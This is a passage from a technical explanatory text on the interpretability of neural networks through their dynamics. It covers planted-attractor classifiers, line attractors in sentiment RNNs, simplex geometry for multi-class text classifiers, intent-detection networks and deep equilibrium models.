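If the other parameters are held constant, this equation is linear in A₁. The Fashion-MNIST classifier has 784 units and 1,000 hidden units, so A₁ has 784,000 entries, but ten classes impose only 7,840 equations, which leaves most of A₁ undetermined. A solution exists whenever the columns of S are linearly independent. This requires distinct class points and at least as many hidden units as classes. When both conditions hold, a random starting choice of the other parameters almost always makes the columns independent.

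To find every solution, Pacifico and colleagues factorise S as QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same directions as the columns of S, and R is a small triangular matrix. The solutions are

A₁ = YR⁻¹Qᵀ + W(I − QQᵀ)

where W can be any matrix of the right size. The factor I − QQᵀ removes the part of the hidden activity that lies along the class directions, so W acts only on the remainder. At a class point there is no remainder. Multiplying the right-hand side by S therefore gives Y, whatever W is. Training adjusts W, A₂, b₁ and b₂, and the program recomputes Q and R from their current values, so the class points remain exact fixed points at every training step.

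The constraint only slightly limits the network's flexibility. A companion paper, *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues, 2026), proves that with enough hidden units the constrained network can approximate, to any accuracy within a bounded region, any continuous velocity field that vanishes at the chosen points. The proof starts from an ordinary network that approximates the field, adds one hidden unit per class point to cancel the small error there, and shows that these corrections stay small everywhere else. This flexibility is a drawback for explanation, because a network that can approximate every field with the ten required fixed points can also approximate fields with an eleventh.

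The construction also does not make the class points stable. The Jacobian at a class point is −I + A₁DA₂, where D contains the slopes of the hidden units' activation functions at that point. W does not affect the velocity at the point, but it affects how the velocity changes nearby.

A one-dimensional state shows the difference between a fixed point and a stable one. Suppose the class point is at 1, b₁ is zero, and two sigmoid hidden units (whose activity follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) have activities 0.6 and 0.8 there. The formula then allows the output weights 0.6 + 0.8w and 0.8 − 0.6w, with w free. Their total contribution to the velocity, 0.6(0.6 + 0.8w) + 0.8(0.8 − 0.6w), equals 1 for every w and cancels the leak, so the class point is always a fixed point. If the weights into the hidden units are 5 and −5, the Jacobian there is −0.92 + 1.44w, so the class point is stable at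 w = 0 but unstable at w = 1.

Stability therefore has to come from training. The *terminal loss* is the average squared distance between the class point and the state at a fixed final time T, with no term for stability. To test whether stability emerges anyway, Pacifico and colleagues started a Fashion-MNIST classifier with parameters that made every class point unstable in every direction. All 7,840 eigenvalues (784 for each of ten points) had positive real parts. In a single run, after 80 passes through the training data, all had negative real parts and test accuracy was 87.5 percent. They argue that an unstable point pushes away the states that approach it, so the loss cannot become small until the point attracts them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the class points were slightly unstable under ordinary initialisation and became stable in all five runs.

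When Pacifico and colleagues planted the Fashion-MNIST class points very far from the data, some remained unstable after training. Some paths were close enough to an unstable class point at time T to receive the correct label, but then moved away from it. It would be wrong to explain those labels by attraction, because the class points they were based on were not attractors.

The error is possible because the readout returns the class whose planted point is nearest to the state at time T, even if the state is far from that point or still moving.

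### Labels that change along the way

The spiral experiments show how far a distance-based label can differ from the behaviour of the dynamics. In the first, 30,000 points in the plane formed two interleaved spirals, one per class, each making a full turn. Each point's coordinates were the starting state, and the class points lay at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The network had 300 hidden units and took 40 steps of length 0.03, so T was 1.2. It classified 92.2 percent of the test points correctly. For spirals with two turns, Pacifico and colleagues doubled the hidden units and the steps, and accuracy was 93.9 percent. This stayed about the same when they continued the run to t = 30, so the result did not depend on stopping at a favourable time.

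Applying the readout at each step before the end gives a series of provisional labels. With one turn, the margin defined in the last section crossed zero at least twice for 8.4 percent of test inputs, so their labels switched between right and wrong at least twice. With two turns, the share was 39.9 percent.

These switches changed only which class point was nearest, not the outcome, because a path cannot leave its basin. With class points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the nearest one depends only on the sign of the horizontal coordinate, so the label switches whenever the path crosses the vertical axis. In the two-turn network, the flow winds around the origin along the spiral arms, so many paths must cross the axis on the way to their class point. More winding produces more crossings but doesn't make it less certain where the path will end.

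Some paths in the one-turn experiment show the gap. Pacifico and colleagues ran the trained network to t = 6, five times the training horizon of T = 1.2, and plotted 40 test inputs whose label switched at least twice before the state converged to the correct class point. All 40 started on the correct side of the axis. The flow carried them to the wrong side by about t = 0.2, and their margins fell to about −0.75. They returned at times between 0.3 and 1.9. Four returned only after T, so the classifier mislabelled them even though they had been in the correct basin from the start.

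More generally, a change of coordinates can make switches in the nearest class point appear, disappear or move, even though the underlying process stays the same. If one stretches or bends the state space smoothly and rewrites the update rule to match, every path still leads to the same attractor, but distances change, so a different class point may be nearest for part of the path.

Pacifico and colleagues also record a *final decision time* for each input, the last moment before T at which the provisional label changes. With one turn, the label never changed for 36 percent of test inputs. The median time was 0.12, a tenth of the full run, and the frequency of longer times fell roughly exponentially. Still, the label changed after 0.9 for 5.3 percent of inputs, and at the last step for 0.5 percent. With two turns, the times were spread much more evenly over the run.

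The decision time measures how long one must wait before the shortcut of choosing the nearest class point gives its final answer. This helps in deciding how long to run the network but, despite the name, does not show when the outcome became fixed.

### A disk inside a ring

In the spiral experiments, the readout sometimes gave the wrong label to a state in the right basin. It can also give the right label to a state in the wrong basin. Pacifico and colleagues took a disk of points from one class and surrounded it with a ring of points from the other. The disk had a radius of about 0.71 and the ring extended from there to radius 1, so the two had equal areas. The class point for the disk was at (1.5, 0) and the one for the ring at (−1.5, 0), both outside the data. The network was the same as in the one-turn spiral experiment.

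In the plane, no such network can send every point to its own class point. A closed loop of ring points surrounds the disk. As the states move, the loop can bend and stretch, but paths of a differential equation cannot cross, so the disk stays inside it. If the whole loop ended up close to the ring's class point, the disk would end up there too. A flow could still send most points to the correct class point by stretching a thin strand of the ring around the disk's destination. Training did not find that solution in any of six runs from different initial parameters.

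The average test accuracy was nevertheless 93.4 percent, better than the result on the one-turn spirals. But no test point from the disk finished within 0.3 of the disk's class point, and the median distance was 1.03. In the run that Pacifico and colleagues plot, an unplanned stable point had formed inside the disk, at about (0.43, 0.02), and the disk points settled there. The ring points flowed around the disk to their own class point. The disk's class point had a basin, but the basin lay outside the data and no input entered it.

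The disk points received the correct label because the unplanned attractor happened to be on the disk's side of the readout boundary. That boundary is the line halfway between the two class points, here the vertical axis. The attractor is to its right, about 1.07 from the disk's class point and 1.93 from the ring's. The nearest-point rule therefore gives the disk's label to states that never approach the disk's attractor.

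Two further experiments support this interpretation. In one, Pacifico and colleagues lengthened the run to T = 3 and moved the disk's class point to (3.5, 0), which shifted the readout boundary to the edge of the data and put both classes on the ring's side of it. A point that came to rest inside the disk would now get the wrong label, and average accuracy fell to 77.6 percent, with large differences between runs. In the other, they kept the original class points but assigned the labels by left and right instead of disk and ring. Without nesting, the same planar network reached 99.98 percent accuracy, and 99.8 percent of the test points finished within 0.3 of their class point, so poor optimisation was not the cause.

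The researchers solved this problem by adding a third coordinate, initially zero, to every data point and class point. They left the rest of the experiment unchanged, and accuracy rose to 99.5 percent. This time, 94 percent of the disk points and 89 percent of the ring points finished within 0.3 of their class point. The disk points passed below the original plane, under the ring, and then rose to their class point, while many of the ring points moved above the plane. None moved more than 0.3 from it. Dupont and colleagues had described both the problem and the solution for ordinary neural ODEs in 2019.

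These results matter for explanation because the usual checks would have missed the problem in the plane. Accuracy was high, and the disk's class point was a fixed point by construction and had a basin. These facts could have made it convincing, but false, to say that any disk point received its label because its class attractor drew it in. After training, the disk's class point influenced those labels only as one of the two points from which the readout measures distance.

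Measuring the distance between the final state and the class point that supposedly attracted it reveals the error. The terminal loss reflects this distance, and it was about twelve times higher in the plane than in three dimensions (0.85 against 0.069). Another simple test is to run the network longer and check whether the distance shrinks. The criterion for a correct answer therefore affects what we can infer about the dynamics from accuracy, and the classifiers in this series do not all use the same criterion.

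| Classifier | Stability of the class points | An answer is correct if | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marino and colleagues | Guaranteed before training | At least 95% of units end with the right sign | 98.06% | 88.21% |
| Chicchi and colleagues | Checked after training | The right pattern has the largest inner product with the final state | 97.2% | – |
| Gagliani and colleagues | Checked after training | The right class point is nearest | 98.58% | – |
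| Pacifico and colleagues | Checked after training | The right class point is nearest | – | about 89.2% |

The 95 percent criterion counts only images whose final state closely resembles the class pattern. A classifier that picks the class pattern nearest to the final state could score just as highly even if many of its states settled elsewhere. To explain such a classifier's output by attraction, we need to know how far the final states are from the class patterns, as well as the accuracy.

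Even in three dimensions, part of the path is arbitrary. The data are symmetric about the original plane, so the initial parameters, not the data, determine which class goes under and which goes over. "The disk passed under the ring" can therefore be true of one trained network and false of another with the same data and almost the same accuracy. The claim that the classes separate by using the extra dimension is likely to hold more widely, because they cannot separate in the plane.

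### Clothing and photographs

On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier's starting state is each picture's 784 pixel values, with no other network processing them first. Pacifico and colleagues compared the classifier with an ordinary feedforward network that had the same number of parameters, about 1.57 million. Over five runs, the feedforward network averaged 89.48 percent accuracy and the attractor classifier about 89.2 percent. The attractor classifier needed about 80 times as many arithmetic operations per picture, because it applies its velocity field 80 times, and each pass through the training data took four times as long. The researchers say their method neither improves accuracy nor reduces computation.

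After 43 of the 80 steps, accuracy on the validation images was within 0.1 percentage points of its final value. Stopping there gave 89.16 percent accuracy on the test set and nearly halved the number of operations.

Early stopping also affects what the path can explain. If the label is already available at step 43, the last 37 steps bring the state closer to rest but are probably not part of the reason for most labels. A classifier stopped at step 43 answers before it reaches an attractor. Its output depends on which class point is nearest at that step, and nobody has to check whether the state would have settled there.

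The CIFAR-10 experiment raises a different difficulty. The photographs first pass through a convolutional network, a feedforward network that detects local visual features and reduces each photograph to 320 numbers, which become the starting state of the attractor classifier. The combined system reached 84.4 percent accuracy, against 84.7 percent for the same convolutional network with an ordinary final stage. Less than a tenth of the combined system's 3.7 million parameters belong to the attractor part, and the two parts train together. The convolutional network may therefore learn to place most photographs in the right basin, or even close to the right class point, before any settling begins. The path would then accurately record the last stage of the computation, but finding the features that distinguish a cat from a dog would require examining the convolutional network, which has no such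 path.

### What dynamical interpretability promises

Pacifico and colleagues present dynamical interpretability as a form of mechanistic understanding and give two reasons why their classifier suits it. In an ordinary feedforward network, layers may represent the input in spaces with different numbers of dimensions, so one cannot simply measure how far the representation has moved between layers. In the attractor classifier, every state belongs to the same space, and a single velocity field governs the motion from start to finish. The class points also stay in known positions throughout training, so an analyst doesn't have to search for them.

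The landmarks let an analyst compute the Jacobian at each class point, find the directions in which disturbances fade slowly, or measure how closely a given image approached its class. Their main weakness is that they can omit an attractor that matters, as they did in the disk experiment. To find unplanned attractors, an analyst has to run the network for a long time from many inputs, or search for fixed points with the methods described in the first section.

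Pacifico and colleagues offer a second reading of the same equations, in which the state is one population of units and the hidden layer is another that reacts much faster. Activity passes from the state to the hidden layer through A₂ and returns through A₁. A class point is stable if this loop does not strengthen a disturbance faster than the leak removes it. This reading gives the stability condition a physical meaning, but the researchers have not yet used it to explain individual outputs.

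They also caution that planting fixed points does not make the trained system transparent, and that some of its behaviour may be hard to analyse mathematically. The equations resemble Hopfield's, but training does not force the loop through A₁ and A₂ to be symmetric, so there may be no energy that always decreases. One has to test each trained network to find out whether its state settles and which starting states lead to which class.

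Such testing is easy in the plane. Pacifico and colleagues mapped the labels by running the network from a grid of starting states and colouring each state according to the result. A grid with 100 values along each axis would take 10,000 runs. For pictures with 784 pixels, even two values per pixel would take 2⁷⁸⁴ runs, a number with more than 230 digits, so the basins of an image classifier are known only where someone has sampled them.

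## What do fixed points explain in a network that reads text?

In the classifiers with planted points, the image enters once, as the starting state, and the designer knows where each class belongs. A recurrent network that reads text has neither feature. It receives a new word at every update,

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

where h(t) is the state after word t and x(t) is the list of numbers that represents the word. When the text ends at word T, a readout turns h(T) into a label. Nobody chose the fixed points, and the state cannot come to rest while words keep arriving. Someone who wants to explain the label by fixed points therefore has to find them first, and then work out what they do to a state that every new word pushes.

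### Finding points that nobody planted

Researchers usually find fixed points with the search that Sussillo and Barak published in 2013. It starts from states that the network visits and looks for states that change little in one update without input. The average squared change is called q. States where q falls below a chosen threshold count as fixed or slow points, and the analyst computes the Jacobian at each. Because the search reduces q instead of following the network's own motion, it can also find saddles and unstable points, which rarely show up when the network runs.

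The founding application of fixed-point analysis to text is *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues. Their threshold for counting a state as a fixed point was 10⁻⁸, so a typical unit changes by at most about 0.0001 per update, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even if every update moved the state in the same direction, a typical unit would drift by only about 0.02 over the 175 words of an average review in their largest dataset. Other thresholds gave similar results.

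How slowly a state must move to count as fixed depends on how long the network runs and what one wants to study. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, call a state fixed if it stays roughly in place for the length of an average text. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, require the point to move much less per update than the nearby disturbances they want to track.

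A search with a strict threshold on q can miss places where the state slows down without stopping, as a one-unit network shows. In the first section, the rule a(k+1) = tanh(2a(k) + c) lost one of its two stable states when c exceeded about 0.53. At c = 0.54 the lower one no longer exists, but the state still slows down near where it was. Starting from −0.96, the unit takes about 40 updates to become positive and spends about half of that time between −0.75 and −0.65. This remnant of a vanished fixed point is called a *ghost*. It would act as an attractor in a network that reads 20 words but only cause a delay in one that reads 200. Where the state moves most slowly, q is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so a search that keeps only points with q below 10⁻⁸ would discard the ghost.

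The search can also miss points that lie far from every recorded state, or return points that the network's state never approaches while reading text. Setting the input to zero is another simplification, since a network in use receives a word at every update. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues repeated their analysis with the average word in place of zero and got the same results, but the average word was already almost exactly zero.

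### A line that stores a running total

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a review is positive or negative. They used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On each dataset they trained a plain recurrent network and three gated kinds (the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate network), whose learned gates control how much of the old state each update keeps. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

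Individual units of this LSTM rose and fell in no obvious pattern, but two or three directions in the state space accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the state across 1,000 test reviews. Along these directions, the state started near the middle. Positive words moved it towards one end, negative words moved it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

This suggested a line attractor, and the researchers tested its implications. When they started the network from a random state it had visited before and gave it no words, its state almost stopped changing within a few updates. The search returned about 500 approximate fixed points for each kind of network, and these lay along a single curve that pointed in the same direction as the readout weights. The number 500 is arbitrary, since a search can find any number of points on a continuous line. At each point, disturbances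 in nearly every direction died out within a few words, but those along the curve lasted for about a thousand.

Positive and negative reviews share one line in this network, whereas Hopfield's network and the planted classifiers have separate basins for different answers. The label depends on which side of the line's midpoint the state is on when the text ends. The readout value directly gives the distance to the other answer, so there is no need to search for a basin boundary.

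### What one word contributes

Near a fixed point h\*, one can replace the update rule by its linear approximation. Write Δh(t) for the displacement of the state from h\*. Then

Δh(t) ≈ J_rec Δh(t−1) + J_inp x(t)

where J_rec is the Jacobian at h\* and J_inp contains the derivatives of the update with respect to the input. Word t first adds J_inp x(t) to the state. The next update multiplies this addition by J_rec, the one after that multiplies it again, and by the end of the text the word's contribution is

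J_rec^(T−t) J_inp x(t)

If the state started at h\*, its final displacement is the sum of these terms, one for each word. Multiplying a word's term by the readout weights gives how much that word raised or lowered the final score.

Like any small disturbance, a contribution along a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks to a share λᵏ of its size after k further words.

| Eigenvalue | Left after 10 words | After 70 words | After 175 words |
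|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.06% | less than a millionth |
| 0.99 | 90% | 49% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 93% | 84% |

In the Yelp network, the slowest direction corresponds to the last row and the next two roughly to the middle one. A word's effect in any other direction is gone within a few dozen words at most. So a word at the start of a long review can influence the label only if part of its push on the state is along the slowest direction. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested this with 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, chosen by their weights in a separate word-counting classifier. At every fixed point, positive and negative words pushed the state opposite ways along the slowest direction, and neutral words had little effect along it.

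We can read reasons word by word from this path, but not from the path of a planted classifier. The inputs arrive one at a time, so each step belongs to a particular word, and the line preserves the step. An end state slightly on the positive side could result from one mildly positive word or from ten positive words and nine negative ones. The path distinguishes these cases, so it passes the added-information test. This account can also be tested, because if it is right, deleting a word should change the final score by roughly that word's contribution.

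This depends on the line of fixed points. In any recurrent network with a linear readout, one can assign to each word the change in score that occurred while the network read it, and these changes always add up to the total change in score. But part of the change at word t may be the fading effect of earlier words, and the effect of word t may itself fade before the end. The change at a word approximates that word's lasting contribution only when the state stays put between informative words. The same property has a drawback, because the line would also store random disturbances.

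### How well the sum reproduces the network

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested the linear account by predicting each state of the LSTM from the previous one, using the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. The typical error was about 10 percent of the size of the state. This is weaker support for the account than it seems, because a single word may move the state only slightly. If a word changes the state by a tenth of its size, predicting no change also gives an error of 10 percent.

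The errors accumulated over many words, and the two paths diverged. The linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. The researchers attribute this to the approximation rather than to linear models in general, because a linear model they trained directly on the reviews was only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM. The formula describes what the network does near each point, but it can't replace the network. For a particular review, it's safer to measure a word's contribution by changing the word and rerunning the network.

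Even so, counting words explains much of the networks' behaviour. A *bag-of-words* classifier gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores, ignoring word order. On IMDB it classified 88.5 percent of reviews correctly, more than any of the four recurrent networks, which ranged from 86.9 to 88.0 percent. On Yelp it reached 93.4 percent, slightly more than the plain recurrent network, but the gated networks reached between 95.1 and 95.8 percent. Summing word scores cannot fully explain that gain of roughly two points.

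### Words that change other words

This explanation leaves out context, such as the word "not", which has little sentiment of its own but reverses the sentiment of the words after it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that shuffling the words of each Yelp review lowered a GRU's accuracy by about four percentage points, close to that of the bag-of-words classifier.

The researchers invented a small language to isolate the mechanism. Its ordinary words have scores from −2 ("awful") to +2 ("awesome"). "Extremely" doubles the next word's score, and "not" reverses the scores of the next four words. In this language, "good not the awesome good" would total +4 if "not" were ignored, but the correct total is −2.

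A GRU that learned to track the correct total again had a line attractor. "Extremely" and "not" pushed its state off the line, into regions where the network responds differently to its next input, so J_inp in the formula depends on the state. After "not", for example, "bad" moved the state in the positive direction. The state stayed off the line for one word after "extremely" and for four after "not", as the rules of the language require.

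Nobody had specified which words modify others for the GRU trained on Yelp, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp. Words with the largest effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less expected ones such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning". Two directions accounted for 96 percent of the variation among the states these words produced. In the plane defined by those directions, negating words lay on one side and intensifying words on the other. The displacement faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words, so most of the effect was gone after about ten words.

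These excursions do not show up in the two directions in which the state varies most, which are the two researchers usually plot. A standard plot would therefore show the state moving along the line but omit the step that reversed a word's meaning. The readout also helps little, since it mainly follows movement along the line. Someone who watches only the most visible changes could easily overlook this decisive step, just as they could overlook the unchanged units in the eight-unit memory.

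Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also intervened on the network by removing the part of its state that lay in the modifier directions at every update. The network could still add up positive and negative words, but it no longer distinguished "not awesome" from "awesome". Accuracy over the whole test set fell by about as much as it did when they shuffled the words. Removing randomly chosen directions had almost no effect. This is much stronger evidence than the alignment of a curve with the readout, because it shows that the network uses these directions.

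They found smaller effects at the beginning and end of a review. The GRU's learned starting state lies away from the line, in a position like the one that "extremely" produces, so the network gives extra weight to the first words. Correcting the starting state reduced test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. The last words also count for more, because a word's effect on the readout is large at first and takes about 50 further words to settle to its lasting value, and the review ends before that happens. The position of these words in the review is therefore part of the reason for the score.

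Finally, the researchers used what they had learned to extend the bag-of-words classifier. They let 400 modifier words temporarily change the scores of the words after them and gave the first and last words separate weights. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57 to 95.63 percent, closing about 90 percent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84 percent. On IMDB, the extended classifier did better than the GRU but worse than the LSTM. This is good evidence that they identified what makes the GRU better than word counting. It doesn't show that the two models agree on individual reviews, since models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

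### More than two classes

Aitken and colleagues asked what replaces the line when there are more than two classes. They began with an artificial language that has one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. The correct label is the class whose word appears most often. With three classes, more than 97 percent of the variation in the network's state lay in a plane, and the states filled an equilateral triangle. Each evidence word pushed the state towards one corner, and the network output the label of the corner nearest its final state.

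In general, N classes produced a region shaped like a *simplex* with N−1 dimensions, which is a line segment in one dimension, a triangle in two and a tetrahedron in three. The sentiment line is the two-class case. The researchers confirmed the pattern for up to ten classes in the artificial language. News articles sorted into three or four topics also gave a triangle and a tetrahedron, though less regular ones.

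The number of dimensions is N−1 because the label depends only on how the class scores compare. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the label, so the network needs to store only N−1 differences. When a text can carry several labels at once, the overall amount of evidence matters too. Networks that could tag a comment with "admiration", "approval", both or neither used two full dimensions, and in an artificial version of the task their slow points formed a square.

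With several classes, one can also answer Lipton's question of why one thing happened rather than another. If r_i and r_j are the readout weights for two classes, then

(r_i − r_j) · J_rec^(T−t) J_inp x(t)

is the amount by which word t favoured class i over class j. The word "football" might strongly favour sport over business and have no bearing on the choice between business and science. The explanation changes with the foil, as it should, and the same path supplies both versions.

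But the dimension isn't always N−1. For Yelp reviews with one to five stars, the rule predicts four dimensions, but Aitken and colleagues found two. One corresponds roughly to how positive a word is and the other to how strong it is, so "okay" is itself evidence for three stars. They could predict these shapes without looking at the network, using a standard analysis of how often each word occurs in each class. Stronger penalties on large weights during training also reduce the number of dimensions. The shape therefore explains what networks trained on such data have to keep track of. Explaining why a particular text got its label still requires the path the network's state took as it read that text.

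### Seven intents and three attractors

In intent detection, a voice assistant decides what a user wants, such as a weather forecast or a song. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) applied the same methods to SNIPS, a dataset of about 14,500 short requests in seven equally common categories. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), by the same researchers, extended the work.

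By the end of a request, the states had separated into seven clear groups, one per intent, and each group lay almost exactly in the direction of the readout weights for its intent. This resembles the simplex, but the states often varied in only four or five dimensions rather than the six the rule predicts, and the number depended on the size and type of the network.

The search for fixed points started from over 25,000 visited states and, surprisingly, found separate stable points instead of a continuous region. A GRU with 16 units had three stable points and three saddles with one unstable direction. A GRU with 10 units had five stable points and six such saddles, and each pair of stable points had one of these saddles between them. Every network had fewer stable points than intents.

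Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues suggest that attractors can be thought of as the centres of the regions that represent the intents. This cannot be true of every intent, because they found only three stable points for seven intents. At least four intents have no stable point of their own, so attraction to such a point cannot be the reason for those labels. The network answers correctly because the readout acts as soon as the request ends, when the state is in the right region but need not be at rest. If the search found every attractor, the 16-unit GRU should eventually be able to give at most three different answers when left running without further words, and one could test this by running it. In 2024 Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues left the role of the fixed points and their basins to future work.

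### What rare classes do to the geometry

The 2026 paper also covers ATIS, a set of real enquiries about air travel in which almost 74 percent of the sentences ask about flights. The researchers trained a GRU with 64 units and analysed the 16 intents found in both the training and test data. The GRU's accuracy was 93.7 percent, but always answering "flight" would have given 71 percent.

The final states for common intents formed separate groups, while those for most rare intents overlapped in one dense region. The states varied in nine dimensions, whereas the simplex rule predicts fifteen for 16 classes. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues measured separation and alignment for each intent. *Separation* (the silhouette score) runs from −1 to 1 and is high when an intent's final states are closer to each other than to those of the nearest other intent. *Alignment* is the cosine of the angle between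 the intent's readout weights and the centre of its group. The F1 score in the table combines the share of an intent's sentences that the network found with the share of its guesses of that intent that were right.

| Intent | Training sentences | Test sentences | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
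| quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Requests about meals failed on both measures. For flight numbers, the researchers conclude that the network grouped the sentences together but pointed the readout in the wrong direction. Requests about aircraft were poorly separated from the others, but the readout was well aimed and still identified them fairly often.

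The distinction is useful because it separates errors in the path from errors in the readout that follows. For flight numbers, no study of attractors would reveal the fault. But the evidence for the individual patterns is weak. Several rest on fewer than ten test sentences, and "quantity" scores well on both measures yet has an F1 of only 0.55. Alignment also does not account for the length of the readout weights or the constant that the readout adds for each class, either of which could put a rare class at a disadvantage. One could settle the matter for flight numbers by turning the readout weights towards the group and checking whether the errors disappear.

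### Jumping between stable states

A line or a simplex suits a network that adds up evidence. When stable points are separate, with saddles between them, the network may instead stay at one until an input pushes it to the next. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2020) developed this idea in *Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks Behaviour via Excitable Network Attractors*. An *excitable network attractor* is a set of stable states joined by connections that the network follows only if an input pushes it hard enough. They extract the states and connections from the path of a running network, and recommend the method for tasks with a limited number of stable states and transitions. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory is one such task.

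The one-unit network a(k+1) = tanh(2a(k) + c) shows how the reasons differ. Suppose it starts at rest at −0.96 with c = 0, and each input changes c for one update. After a single input of 1.3, the state returns to −0.96. Two such inputs in a row move it past the boundary at 0, and it settles at +0.96. If one update without input separates them, the state moves too far back toward −0.96 for the second input to bring it across. On a line attractor, the two inputs would add up however long the gap.

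An explanation of this unit's output therefore has to identify the input that moved the state across the boundary and the state just before that input arrived, rather than assign each input a fixed share. Weaker inputs, if far enough apart, would not have changed the output, however many there were. Because the SNIPS networks have fixed points, this kind of explanation could plausibly apply to them, but establishing that would require showing that particular words in a request move the state from one basin to another.

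### How far the method has reached

The main results on sentiment and topics date from 2019 and 2020 and concern a kind of recurrent network that transformers have since largely replaced in language processing. The 2026 work on intents still uses small recurrent networks, with at most 64 units in the ATIS experiment, and Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues leave the extension to transformers for future work.

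This explanation does not extend easily to transformer language models. A recurrent network has to carry all its information about earlier words in a single state of fixed size, so it matters a great deal whether a word's contribution survives. A standard transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier word and can use it at any later point, so J_rec^(T−t) has no direct counterpart. The tasks also differ. Aitken and colleagues point out that adding up evidence cannot by itself solve translation or language modelling, though they think it may be a component of networks that do.

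## If many paths reach the same fixed point, what does the path explain?

When a recurrent network reads text one word at a time, each step of its path corresponds to a word, so the path can show what each word contributed. The path can't show this when the network receives the whole input at every update. If the state also ends at the same fixed point wherever it starts, many paths lead to the same output, and it is unclear why any one of them should count as the reason. The designers of some networks define the output by the fixed point alone, which makes the path optional.

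### An output defined by an equation

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from networks that apply the same layer many times and feed in the input each time. In such networks the state often changes less with every application, so they asked what an infinitely deep version would compute. If it converges, the result is a state z\* that satisfies

z\* = F(z\*, x)

where x is the input. A *deep equilibrium model*, or DEQ, reads its output from this state. Finding z\* means finding a root of F(z, x) − z, a value of z that makes the expression zero, and any root-finding method will do.

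The simplest method is to apply F repeatedly, which is ordinary settling. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which estimates from earlier steps how F(z, x) − z changes with z and uses that estimate to move towards the root. According to *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025), Anderson's method, which combines several past states into the next one, has since become popular because it takes less computation and performs better.

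On WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million words of real text, a DEQ transformer predicted text slightly better than an 18-layer transformer of the same size, with a perplexity of 23.2 against 23.6 (lower is better). Training used 3.7 gigabytes of memory instead of 9.0, but DEQs of this kind took about 1.8 times as long to run.

When the solver can be chosen freely, a recorded path may reflect the solver rather than the network. For example, the one-number network z = 0.5z + x with x = 1 has the fixed point 2. Applying the rule repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Newton's method, on which Broyden's is based, reaches 2 in one step because the equation is linear. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses *damping*, which moves the state only a fraction η of the way to F(z, x) at each step. With η = 0.5, the path from 0 begins 0.5, 0.875, 1.16.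 All three methods produce the same output from the same network and input.

Anderson's method also computes each state from several earlier ones, so the current state alone does not determine the rest of the path. Anyone who overwrites the state to test an explanation must therefore decide what to do with the solver's stored history.

A root-finder can even return a fixed point that is not an attractor. The rule z = 3z + x with x = 1 has its fixed point at −0.5. Applying the rule repeatedly from −0.4 gives −0.2, 0.4 and 2.2, which are further and further from the fixed point, but Newton's method finds −0.5 in one step. For this reason, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) point out in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, a DEQ is more general than an infinitely deep network. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a transformer. After 12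 passes through the training data, applying its layer repeatedly tended to make the state oscillate around the fixed point, while Broyden's method converged steadily.

Damping can turn such a point into an attractor. An eigenvalue of −1.5 makes plain updates overshoot by more each time, but with η = 0.5 the eigenvalue becomes −0.25 and the overshoot dies out. Movahedi and colleagues prove that damping does not move the fixed points. Whether the state settles at one can therefore depend on a solver setting.

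### Explaining the output from the end state

An explanation of a DEQ's output can do without the path. Suppose the input changes by a small amount dx and the fixed point moves by dz. The equation holds before and after the change, so to a first approximation

dz = J dz + (∂F/∂x) dx

where J is the Jacobian of F with respect to the state. Collecting the dz terms gives

dz/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂x

Both derivatives on the right are taken at the fixed point, so neither the starting state nor the solver appears. Bai and colleagues derived a version of this formula to train the network without storing its intermediate states and "without regard for the solution path that brought it there". The formula fails only if J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which happens when a fixed point is about to vanish, as one did in the one-unit network when c reached about 0.53.

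The formula shows which parts of the input mattered, which a single path could not do. The matrix ∂F/∂x has one column for each number in the input. As with the words in the topic classifiers, multiplying by the difference between two classes' readout weights shows how much a small change in each input number would favour one class over the other. Unlike in the classifiers with planted attractors, this effect doesn't fade as the state settles, because the input still acts at the end. But the formula covers only small changes, so finding out what would happen if half the image were missing requires solving the equation again.

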